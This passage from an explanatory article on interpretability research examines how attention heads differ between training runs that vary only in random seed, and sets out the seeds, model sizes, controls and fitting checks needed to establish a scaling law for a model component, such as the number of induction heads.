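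Larger weight-sparse models were easier to interpret in the sense that their circuits were smaller. Gao and colleagues found this, along with lower loss, when they widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights constant. They fitted no formula to the trend, and they measured the size of circuits, not the clarity of individual heads. Ordinary models grow differently, since almost all of their added weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is about the size of the smallest Pythia models.

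## How much do heads differ between runs that differ only in random seed?

Training runs that differ only in their seed usually develop heads with the same well-known functions at about the same point in training. But these heads may be in different layers, and many heads in the middle layers of one run have only a loose match in another.

Most comparisons of heads across model sizes use one run per size. If heads differ as much between two runs of the same size as between two models of different sizes, an apparent scaling trend may be noise.

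### Matching heads across 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured the differences directly in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without MLP blocks, using Adam and AdamW. Counting each optimizer separately, this gives 24 architectures, and they trained each one with 50 seeds. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with five seeds per optimizer, bringing the total to 26 architectures and 1,210 models.

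The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so Bali and colleagues matched heads by their attention patterns. To score a head in one refit, which they call the anchor, they did the following:

1. They ran the same prompt through the anchor and another refit, and wrote out each head's attention pattern as one long list of weights.
2. They computed the cosine similarity between the anchor head's list and the list of every head in the same layer of the other refit. This is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same token.
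3. They averaged the similarities over 100 prompts and kept the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
4. They repeated this for every other refit and averaged the results.

The stability of head h is therefore

S(h) = [max s₁(h, j) + max s₂(h, j) + … + max s_R(h, j)] / R

where s_n(h, j) is the average similarity between h and head j in refit n, each maximum is over all heads j in the layer, and R is the number of other refits. R is 49 for the smaller models and only 4 for GPT-2 small.

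In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

When Bali and colleagues let each head match any head in the other run, stability rose only slightly, so movement between layers doesn't fully explain why middle-layer heads differ between runs. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, although middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

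### What does a stability of 0.70 mean?

If one head gives all its attention to a single token and another splits its attention equally between that token and a second one, their similarity is 0.71. Stability is an average over the 49 refits, so a stability of 0.70 could mean that every refit has a rough copy of the head, about as similar as the two heads in this example. It could also mean that 30 refits have a near-perfect copy, with a similarity of 0.95, and the closest match in each of the other 19 has a similarity of 0.31.

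Unrelated heads don't score 0 either. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. For a prompt of T tokens, their similarity is

√[(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T]

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts get longer over this range, and they attribute this to longer prompts allowing more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the drop probably occurs because different heads look more alike on short prompts.

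Heads that attend mostly to the first token also look alike. If two heads each put 80% of their attention on that token and the other 20% on different tokens, their similarity is 0.94, even though the 20% may be the only useful part.

Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle are more distinct. A head that resembles others in its layer is easy to match in any run with a new seed, which could explain some of the dip in the middle layers. A fairer measure would subtract a baseline, such as the head's similarity to its closest match within the same model.

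The matching also isn't one-to-one. If a layer of the anchor has three previous-token heads and the same layer of a refit has one, all three can match it and get a high score. The score therefore doesn't show whether the number of heads of a given type varies between seeds. Requiring mutual matches, as Rosetta Neurons does, would avoid this problem.

### Depth and head count

Bali and colleagues found a wider gap between the most and least stable layers in deeper models, particularly those with 8 and 12 layers. But we would expect the gap to widen even if depth had no effect on stability, because a larger set of layers tends to have more extreme values. If each layer's stability were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations with 2 layers, 2.8 with 8 and 3.3 with 12.

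Layers aren't independent samples. The least stable layer is consistently near the middle, which is good evidence that the dip in stability there is real. It is less certain whether the dip grows as layers are added, and comparing layers at the same relative depth would test this better than comparing extremes.

The 12-layer models also differ from the others in more than depth. Bali and colleagues trained them on 9 billion tokens of one dataset and the others on 2 billion tokens of another. The 12-layer models are wider too, at 768 dimensions instead of 512.

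The gap was slightly smaller with 16 heads per layer than with 8. This could result from the matching procedure, because a head in a 16-head layer has twice as many candidates for its best match. If similarities between unrelated heads were normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a head with no real counterpart would have an average best-match similarity of 0.71 among 8 candidates and 0.76 among 16. Matching each head against a random 8 of the 16 would remove this advantage.

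The 16-head models are also larger. According to the configuration files, every head has a dimension of 64 and every 2-, 4- or 8-layer model has a width of 512, so the extra heads add parameters instead of dividing up the same width.

### Does weight decay make heads more stable?

AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Compared with Adam, it made heads clearly more stable in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but it made little difference in shallower models with MLPs. Perplexity was nearly the same with both optimizers, so a training choice that barely affects perplexity can greatly affect how well a model's heads match those in another run.

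Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 architectures with at least four layers, although it was close to zero in one of them. (With only two layers, a correlation can only be 1 or −1.)

Larger query weights tend to make attention sharper, and this affects the similarity score. Suppose that two heads choose between ten tokens and favour different ones:

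| Weight on favoured token | Weight on each other token | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In both rows, the heads give the most attention to different tokens, but they look almost identical when their attention is diffuse. AdamW could therefore raise stability just by making attention less sharp. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW reduces the size of the heads' outputs, but this doesn't show whether heads in different refits attend most to the same token more often. Comparing attention entropy under the two optimizers would help show whether AdamW makes attention more diffuse.

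In the configuration files for GPT-2 small, AdamW also has twice the learning rate of Adam, so the improvement in that model may not be due to weight decay alone.

### Are unstable heads more important?

Bali and colleagues ablated each head in the anchor by setting its output to zero, then measured how much perplexity rose. Within each layer, they correlated the heads' stability with this rise. The correlation tended to become more negative in later layers, where removing less stable heads raised perplexity more than removing stable ones. If this holds up, the heads most worth understanding may be the hardest to find in another run.

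The evidence for this is weak. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than −0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The plain-language summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* on the website of the machine learning conference ICML limits the claim to "some deeper layers".

They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured the stream differently, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA builds a table of how similar the stream vectors are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two models' tables. A CKA of 0.9 for the stream and a cosine similarity of 0.7 between attention patterns are on different scales, so we can't conclude from them that the stream is more stable. Calculating CKA for the heads' outputs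 as well would allow a direct comparison.

The residual stream plausibly differs less between seeds than individual heads do. It is a sum over many components, so differences between heads can partly cancel. Models trained with different seeds also make similar predictions, so they need similar information in the stream by the last layer.

### Fifty Pythia runs

Bali and colleagues trained their 2-, 4- and 8-layer models on only 2 billion tokens. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. Bali and colleagues may therefore have compared some of their models while important heads were still forming. If so, a run whose heads were forming slightly later would look like one with different heads.

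Van der Wal and colleagues assembled the fifty PolyPythia runs, 45 of them new. These runs avoid this problem because each used about 300 billion training tokens, and each has 154 checkpoints. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the training batches, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two causes a difference.

The researchers compared the runs by calculating statistics of each checkpoint's weights and fitting a model that sorts the checkpoints of each size into five states. Most runs went through the states in the same order, and runs of the same size changed state at similar times. The runs with 160 million parameters, for example, left the first state at step 2,000, with no reported variation. The 410M runs were less regular. Even without the two outliers, they left the first state at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of about 22,600 steps. The outliers went back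 to earlier states, and the unusual behavior in their weights began long before their accuracy fell.

These statistics describe all the weights together, so heads could differ a lot between runs that pass through the same states.

The runs' predictions also differ, by an amount that depends on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five PolyPythia runs of each size give to the next token. They found four phases:

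| Training steps | Differences between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Roughly constant | Very little |
| 16–256 | Shrink quickly | How common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Grow quickly | How to use context |
| After 2,000 | Shrink slowly in larger models | Better use of context |

In the last phase, runs of larger models converged with each other faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged and ended up about as far apart as they had started. Predictions for rare words ended up even further apart than at the start, because untrained models all give every token about the same probability.

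The last phase begins around the time induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilise training. The evidence is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that the learning-rate warm-up, which also ends at around step 2,000, may have affected their results.

These results and those of Bali and colleagues can both be true, because different sets of heads can produce the same predictions. Larger models can therefore make more similar predictions across seeds even though deeper models seem to have less similar heads in their middle layers. The models in the two studies also differ in shape and training length, and neither study measured both predictions and heads.

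### Two clusters of outcomes

Some abilities vary between seeds in a way that an average hides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, using 200 seeds for each model size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster.

Here is an invented example in which every run that fails has an accuracy of 0:

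| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Accuracy of successful runs | Mean accuracy | Accuracy of a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 85% | 38% | 0% |
| 3 | 55% | 88% | 48% | 88% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 76% | 95% |

The mean rises steadily, but it doesn't describe either cluster of runs. A typical run jumps from 0% to 88% between sizes 2 and 3, although the share of runs that succeed rises by only ten percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. With one run per size, a researcher could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise. On a similar counting task, seed 93 gave a sharp jump and seed 205 gave an almost straight line.

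Success also required a minimum size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width by adding heads of dimension 64. Above this minimum, more runs succeeded as the models grew. These results suggest that size changes the probability that a model learns a given skill, whereas in the quantization model, every model above a certain size has that skill.

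The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, so that scoring method didn't cause them. They also found clusters in Qwen2.5-0.5B after resetting its last attention layer and output weights and training it further with 80 seeds. Only some of these runs learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format, but their training losses formed a single cluster. A smooth scaling law for loss can therefore hold even when runs have two very different outcomes on a particular task.

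Variation between seeds doesn't change consistently with model size. The 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 varied less than the smaller one, learning the format with every seed. But on a task of turning statements into questions, 3-layer models all scored around 70%, while most 6-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

We expect variation between runs to rise and then fall as a skill becomes learnable. If a fraction p of runs score 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.3 when 10% of runs succeed, 0.5 when half do, and 0.3 again when 90% do, so it can't follow a power law.

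The same could be true of head types, with some runs developing a particular type and others not. A stability of 0.70 might then be an average over two clusters, as in the example of 30 close matches and 19 poor ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't examine their models' heads, so nobody has shown that the successful runs have heads that the others lack.

### What varies and what recurs

The random seed can change which head does a job, which layer that head is in and how strongly it does the job. The jobs that heads do and when the heads appear in training vary less between seeds, at least for the types of head that researchers have looked for.

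Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that help models understand ambiguous words. For example, the adjective shows that "lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". In the main version of Pythia 14M, 76% of one layer 3 head's attention from the noun went to the adjective. When they disabled the attention of this head and another in the same layer, the model became worse at telling the meanings apart.

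They then looked for such heads in nine runs of Pythia 14M with different seeds. The largest changes in attention always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. However, the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

This is probably not independent of Trott's result for previous-token heads, which also have regular timing and less regular positions. In these sentences, the adjective always comes right before the noun. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" between the two words, the strongest layer-3 head mostly attended to "of" instead of the adjective. The attention pattern recurs across seeds, but they didn't repeat this test or the ablations with the other seeds, so we can't be sure that its function recurs too.

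The number of specialised heads can also vary. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) studied video-generation models, in which some heads carry information between frames. It counted how many of these heads became much more selective about which frames they attend to.

| Model | Heads between frames | Heads that became selective, by run |
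|---|---|---|
| 306M | 256 | 17, 10, 21 |
| 760M | 448 | 16, 23 |
| 1.03B | 588 | 75, 26, 23 |

With one run per size, a researcher could have seen the count rise steeply, from 10 to 23 to 75, or barely change, from 21 to 16 to 23. Ha and colleagues explain that many heads were close to the cutoff, so small differences between seeds changed the count a lot.

Other features were more consistent. Every run had selective heads in its first block. The 760M runs also developed the same two main patterns, in which frames attend to themselves or to their neighbours, though these often appeared in different heads. Heads became selective at less regular times than heads in language models do. Within a single 760M run, this happened anywhere from about step 2,000 to after step 60,000.

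The evidence that functions recur comes mostly from studies that chose a function and then searched each run for the head that performs it best. Bali and colleagues instead took every head in one run and looked for its counterpart in the others. Their less encouraging results may come from heads that nobody has named. Well-known types such as previous-token and induction heads could form reliably in every run while the rest vary, much as Rosetta Neurons recur and most other neurons don't. Comparing the stability of the well-known types with that of other heads in the same layers would test this.

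## What experiment would establish a scaling law for a component?

To establish a scaling law for a component, researchers would need to train models of several sizes, with several seeds at each size, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the result for a larger model left out of the fit. They would also need to define the component before looking at the results and change one aspect of the architecture at a time. None of the studies described so far does all of this.

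As a running example, suppose we want to know how the number of induction heads grows with model size.

### Choosing what to count

We need a test that depends on what a head does and works the same way in every model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* has one that uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing a pair A B and ending with another A. A head's selectivity is its attention from the last A to B, divided by what B would get if the head spread its attention evenly. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a head that gives B 20% of its attention has a selectivity of about 51, just above the cutoff of 50. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the same 20% would give a selectivity of about 400, so all models have to be tested on sequences of the same length.

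The number of heads counted depends heavily on the cutoff. Pythia 1B has 3 heads above 50, 6 above 30 and 11 above 10. A researcher who picks the cutoff after seeing the counts can strongly influence the exponent. It would be safer to choose the cutoff using models excluded from the fit, then repeat the analysis with several other cutoffs.

Researchers also have to choose between a count, a share, a mean and a maximum before they measure, because the procedure can determine the result. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models from 124 to 410 million parameters. It ranked the heads by a general measure of specialisation, took the top 30 in models with 144 heads and the top 80 in a model with 384, and counted those with a recognisable attention pattern. Because it examined 21% of the heads in each model and most of them had such a pattern,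 the share had to come out a little below 21%. A separate method gave similar shares for Pythia 160M and 410M, but 26% for Pythia 1B and 5% for OLMo 1B.

For induction heads, a count is a reasonable choice, because we can also use its exponent to work out how the share changes. A maximum would need to be corrected, because larger models have more heads to choose from.

### One architectural change at a time

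*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collects results from 485 language models in more than 40 families. Width, depth and head count grow together within each family, so even a collection this large can't separate their effects.

Even in a series of models with constant depth, the size and number of heads can change in ways that are easy to miss. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models with widths from 64 to 2,048 and gave each layer either 4 heads or one head per 64 dimensions of width, whichever was more. The first three models therefore have 4 heads per layer, and the wider models have more. If the heads divide the width between them, as usual, the head dimension rises from 16 to 64 over the first three models and then stays constant.

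A better design would use several series that meet at one model:

| What changes | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Head dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 8 | 512 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 64 |
| Width | 8 | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 8 | 64 |
| Depth | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Head dimension | 8 | 512 | 8 | 16, 32, 64, 128 |

This takes 13 architectures, because all four series include the model with 8 layers, a width of 512 and 8 heads of dimension 64. The number of heads times their dimension won't always equal the width, so the architecture has to allow the two to differ, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Every change still adds parameters. To check that the parameters alone don't explain a result, we could enlarge the MLP blocks of the smaller models until their parameter counts match those of the larger ones.

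Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a clean comparison in *CoWindow Attention*. They gave each of eight KV heads access to one fixed-length stretch of the distant text and changed only how many different stretches the heads covered. On a recall task with 8,192 tokens, accuracy was 21% when all eight heads saw the same stretch, 33% with two different stretches, 52% with four and 90% with eight. The number of heads and the amount of text each one saw stayed constant, so neither can explain the rise.

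### How much text each model gets

All PolyPythias models trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest got 21,000 tokens per parameter and the largest got 730. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and that it dropped most in the smallest models. Comparing the final checkpoints therefore means comparing small models whose accuracy has already fallen with a larger one whose accuracy hasn't.

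The usual alternative, training on 20 tokens per parameter, would be worse for our example. It would give the 14M model 0.28 billion tokens, the 70M model 1.4 billion, the 160M model 3.2 billion and the 410M model 8.2 billion. In Pythia, induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens. Models with 70M parameters or fewer would stop training before then, so we would see induction heads appear abruptly between 70M and 160M, even if size had no effect on them.

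More generally, suppose that a property is proportional to N^p·D^q, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The exponent we measure for N is p if D is constant, and p + q if D rises in proportion to N. With p = 0.2 and q = −0.2, we would therefore find a scaling law when D is constant but no trend when D rises with N. Training every model size on at least two amounts of text would let us estimate p and q separately. An earlier checkpoint of a longer run is only a rough substitute for a shorter run, because the learning rate hasn't come down yet.

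### Heads and checkpoints are not repeats

A model with 384 heads may seem to provide 384 measurements. But the heads of one model share a seed and train together, so whatever is unusual about a run can affect all of them. If m heads have scores with variance s² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their mean has the variance

s²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

With 384 heads and a correlation of even ρ = 0.1 between them, the mean is about as precise as the mean of 10 independent heads. Treating the heads as independent would make the error bars about a sixth of their correct length. Adding heads can't bring the variance of the mean below ρ·s², where s² is the variance of a single head's measurement, but adding training runs can.

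A result can also hold at several checkpoints of one run but not in other runs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained a 51-million-parameter model with six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, the model depended mostly on four heads in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 98% to 40% at step 800, from 84% to 15% at step 4,000, and from nearly 100% to 17% at step 10,000. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers had little effect at any of these checkpoints. In each of the other five runs, however, the heads that the method picked out were in the last three layers.

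Checkpoints still help to separate the effect of training length from that of size and to average out brief fluctuations, but they can't show how a run with another seed would have turned out. Choshen and colleagues found that fitting a loss law to checkpoints from all but roughly the first tenth of training predicts a larger model's loss much better than fitting it to final losses alone.

Error bars can also mislead readers about how much results vary between repeat runs. Shi and colleagues plot perplexity for five model sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a ring around each point. The rings show how much the readings varied during training, though they look like the spread between repeat runs.

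### How many sizes and how many seeds?

To calculate how precisely a design would measure an exponent, suppose we train k seeds at each size and fit a line to the logarithm of the induction-head count against x, the logarithm of the number of parameters. Runs of the same size differ from each other with a standard deviation of σ. Each size also deviates from the line, with a standard deviation of τ, because of factors that all its runs share, such as an unusual head dimension.

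The average of k runs at one size has the variance τ² + σ²/k, because averaging reduces only the seed noise. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of these averages, with the most weight on the smallest and largest sizes, and its variance is

(τ² + σ²/k) / Sxx

Sxx measures the spread of the model sizes and is the sum of the squared differences between each size's x and the mean of x. For the five PolyPythias sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, Sxx is about 1.33 when x is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count.

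Nobody has measured σ and τ for induction heads, so the values here are only illustrative. Let σ be 0.15, which means that counts typically differ by a factor of 1.4 between seeds, and let τ be 0.05. (For the selective heads in the smallest video models that Ha and colleagues studied, the spread was 0.17.)

| Seeds per size | Standard error of the exponent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.073 |
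| 10 | 0.060 |
| Unlimited | 0.043 |

With one seed per size, a measured exponent of 0.25 would be less than two standard errors from zero, so we couldn't rule out zero growth in the count. With ten seeds, it would be more than four standard errors from zero. Using more than ten seeds would help little, because the standard error can't fall below 0.043 without more sizes or wider spacing between them.

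Widening the range of sizes greatly improves precision. Adding single runs of Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B to one run at each of the five sizes would raise Sxx from 1.33 to 5.4 and give a standard error of 0.068. These seven runs would measure the exponent almost as precisely as fifty runs of the smaller models.

With one run per size, we can't tell seed noise from real differences between sizes. If runs fall into two clusters, as in the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, we could also easily miss the split with only a few seeds. When half the runs fall in each cluster, three seeds have a one in four chance of all landing in the same one. With ten seeds, the chance is about one in 500. The head dimension also doubles between Pythia 410M and 1.4B, so a difference between those models may not be due to size alone.

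### Controls

Measuring an untrained network gives a baseline from before the model has learned anything. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* measures how many different directions a head's output spans. First-layer heads in Pythia start at around 60 directions and fall to between 2 and 30, whereas the paper's hypothesis was that specialised heads would span more as they learn. Ranking heads by the size of the change therefore picked out heads whose output had come to span fewer directions. The final method instead ranks heads by how long their output keeps spanning many directions.

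We can shuffle the inputs to measure how much of a result remains without meaningful text, as in the test of Rosetta Neurons. For induction heads, we can instead measure attention to a randomly chosen token rather than to B. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* did this 500 times per model and used the 99th percentile of the scores as a noise floor.

For ablations, the most important control is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. In a 124M version of GPT-2, removing the six top-ranked heads cut accuracy on the induction task from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 10.6%, so about a third of the drop from removing the top-ranked heads didn't depend on choosing those heads.

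Control heads have to come from the same layers as the heads being tested. In a second run of the 51M model, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed the first-layer heads in the four slots that had mattered in the first run, and accuracy fell from 53% to 25%. It concludes that both runs use these heads. However, the control heads came from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy as much. A match between slots would also be surprising, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

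### One random draw may not be enough

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* normally uses one random set of control heads per test. To check whether one set was enough, it drew eight more for each of three trained models. Each seed in this check determines which control heads to remove, and no model was retrained.

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | First control set | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range |
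|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 points | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 points | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points | 0.65–28.30% |

In OLMo 1B, the first set of heads was typical. In Pythia 1B, removing the first set raised accuracy ninefold, but this result seems unreliable. None of the other eight sets had such a large effect, and the mean accuracy after removing them, 8%, is only about 1.4 standard errors above the accuracy with all heads. Further tests found no consistent explanation.

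*Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends at least five draws if the control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction, and considers one enough if the effect is small. But a single draw can't show which case applies. One of the sets in Pythia 1B lowered accuracy to 0.65%, and a researcher who drew only that set would have thought that almost any heads in these layers were essential. The low variation in OLMo 1B may also be partly because it answers only about 20 of the 2,000 sequences correctly to begin with, so its accuracy can't fall much. Drawing control heads requires no training, so it seems better to use several draws every time.

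### How the best-known fit went wrong

Even with good data, fitting can go wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022 from more than 400 training runs, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of these runs from a figure and refitted the formula without five outliers.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
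|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original team had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, following its other two methods, which contradicted its own formula. The contradiction arose because the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit, as the original team later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

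Early stopping also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling the runs and repeating the fit, but the fitting program barely moved from its starting point each time. They reported an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got a width of about 0.05 and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and got 0.045. It could reproduce the narrow interval by starting every repeat from the same finished fit.

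A researcher can catch such errors by simulating data with a known exponent and checking that the full procedure recovers it. Simulation can also expose problems that more seeds would not fix. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines another of the original methods, which fits parabolas to the losses of models trained with equal compute, and finds systematic errors even in noise-free simulated data.

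### Good fits that disagree

A best fit doesn't establish a scaling law if other formulas fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for formulas that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the formula the standard method produces. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic formulas differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

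This range is partly due to the standard answers not being optimal, as their errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in a simulated example, two formulas within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error possible in each box, and discards the boxes where that error is too high to be nearly optimal. The resulting range doesn't include seed noise, which would have to be added.

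These data sets typically have dozens of runs, while component laws often rest on five sizes or fewer. Here is an invented example for the number of induction heads, with a power law and a straight line in the logarithm of model size:

| Model size | Power law with exponent 0.4 | Straight line in log size |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 31M | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 70M | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 160M | 8.0 | 8.5 |
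| 410M | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| 6.9B | 36 | 18 |

The formulas differ by less than one head at all five measured sizes, but by a factor of two at 6.9B. With the noise assumed earlier, we couldn't reliably tell them apart even with ten seeds per size. So we should decide in advance which rival formulas to fit, including one in which the count doesn't change, and report what each predicts.

Leaving out the floor also distorts the fitted exponent. The quantization model paper reports an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia from a fit without a floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues got nearly twice that when they included one.

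Another choice is whether N includes the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to vectors and back. Each layer has about 12 × width² other parameters, so Pythia 410M has about 16 times as many of these as Pythia 70M, but only 6 times as many parameters in total. Between these two models, an exponent of 0.5 in total parameters would become 0.32 if embeddings were excluded. In Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer models, changing only whether embeddings were counted largely reproduced the disagreement between the Chinchilla law and an earlier one.

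They also found that small neural networks predict the loss of held-out Chinchilla runs with about half the squared error of the usual formula. But they chose the held-out runs at random, so most had sizes within the range of the others. A flexible method can do well on this test and still fail on a model ten times larger.

### Predicting a larger model

Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 loss laws and tested each on the largest models in its family, which they had left out of the fit. The best laws were typically wrong by about 4%. The researchers don't expect much better, because the loss can vary by up to 3.5% between training runs that differ only in their random seed. This variation is also why several small models sometimes predicted the largest model better than one medium-sized model did.

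They compared the laws with a deliberately pessimistic guess, that the largest model would be no better than the best of the smaller ones, which was wrong by 18% on average. A component law needs a similar comparison. If the number of induction heads barely changes with size, almost any formula will predict it well, so an accurate prediction supports the formula only if it is more accurate than guessing that the number stays the same.

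The prediction also has to be precise enough that a result could contradict it. If we fit the five PolyPythias sizes with the illustrative noise from before and predict the count in a single 6.9B model, the prediction has a standard error of 0.32 in log10 units with one seed per size and 0.20 with ten. Two standard errors in either direction is a factor of 4.4 with one seed and 2.5 with ten. Even with ten seeds, a single 6.9B run might not distinguish 36 heads from 18.

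### What it would cost

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The fifty PolyPythias runs have 6.85 billion parameters in total and each used the same number of tokens, so together they took about as much compute as training one 6.9B model on that many tokens. If every model were instead trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the fifty runs would take about as much compute as a single 1.4B model. The largest size accounts for 60% of the compute when token counts are equal and 84% at 20 tokens per parameter.

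Using fewer seeds at the largest size saves money but reduces precision where it matters most. With three seeds at 410M and ten at each other size, the PolyPythias runs would have cost 42% less, but the standard error in the example would have risen from 0.060 to 0.072.

Existing models allow only part of this experiment. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410M because of the cost. They list three other collections of models trained with several seeds. MultiBERTs has 25 runs, but they are all one size and aren't trained to predict the next token. Another has ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes, which is enough to draw a line but not to check whether a line fits. The third has ten runs of a 7B model, but its checkpoints weren't public when they wrote.

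PolyPythias could still support a first test without new training. We could count induction heads in the models from 14M to 160M, fit the rival formulas and predict the average count at 410M. With ten runs at 410M, two standard errors of that average would be a factor of about 1.7. We would have to decide in advance whether to include the two 410M runs with loss spikes. Even a successful prediction would extend the law by a factor of only 2.6 in model size, and the law would apply only to models scaled up the way Pythia models are.

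## How should a finding from one model be worded?

Researchers should word a finding from one model as a claim about that model, then say which other models they expect it to hold for and why.

Some findings describe a mechanism in one trained model, such as an induction head. Another training run may produce that mechanism in a different layer or not at all. Other findings compare a new design with a baseline, often using one training run of each, so the difference may depend on model size, training settings or chance.

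### A design with a 2.5% penalty

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox split the residual stream in two to try to make transformers easier to interpret, with attention heads writing to one part and MLP blocks to the other. They also restricted mixing between heads. Normally, the value and output matrices can combine any dimension of one head with any dimension of another. In the version they recommend, one head's content can reach another only as a whole, multiplied by a single number. With 8 heads and a width of 512, each of these matrices needs 64 numbers instead of 262,144, and a researcher can read them as an 8 × 8 table of connections between heads.

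Kerce and Fox trained models with under 30 million parameters on grade-school teaching materials. The loss was 2.42 with unrestricted mixing between heads and 2.48 with restricted mixing, a penalty of 2.5%. When heads couldn't exchange anything, even through the MLP blocks, the loss was 2.62. Kerce and Fox call the penalty "bounded and predictable" but acknowledge that it may grow in larger models. They tested one size and report no repeat runs.

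Seed noise probably doesn't explain a gap of 0.06. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in loss over five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), 300-million-parameter models trained on only 200 million tokens varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Even with a standard deviation of 0.008, a gap of 0.06 is about five times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

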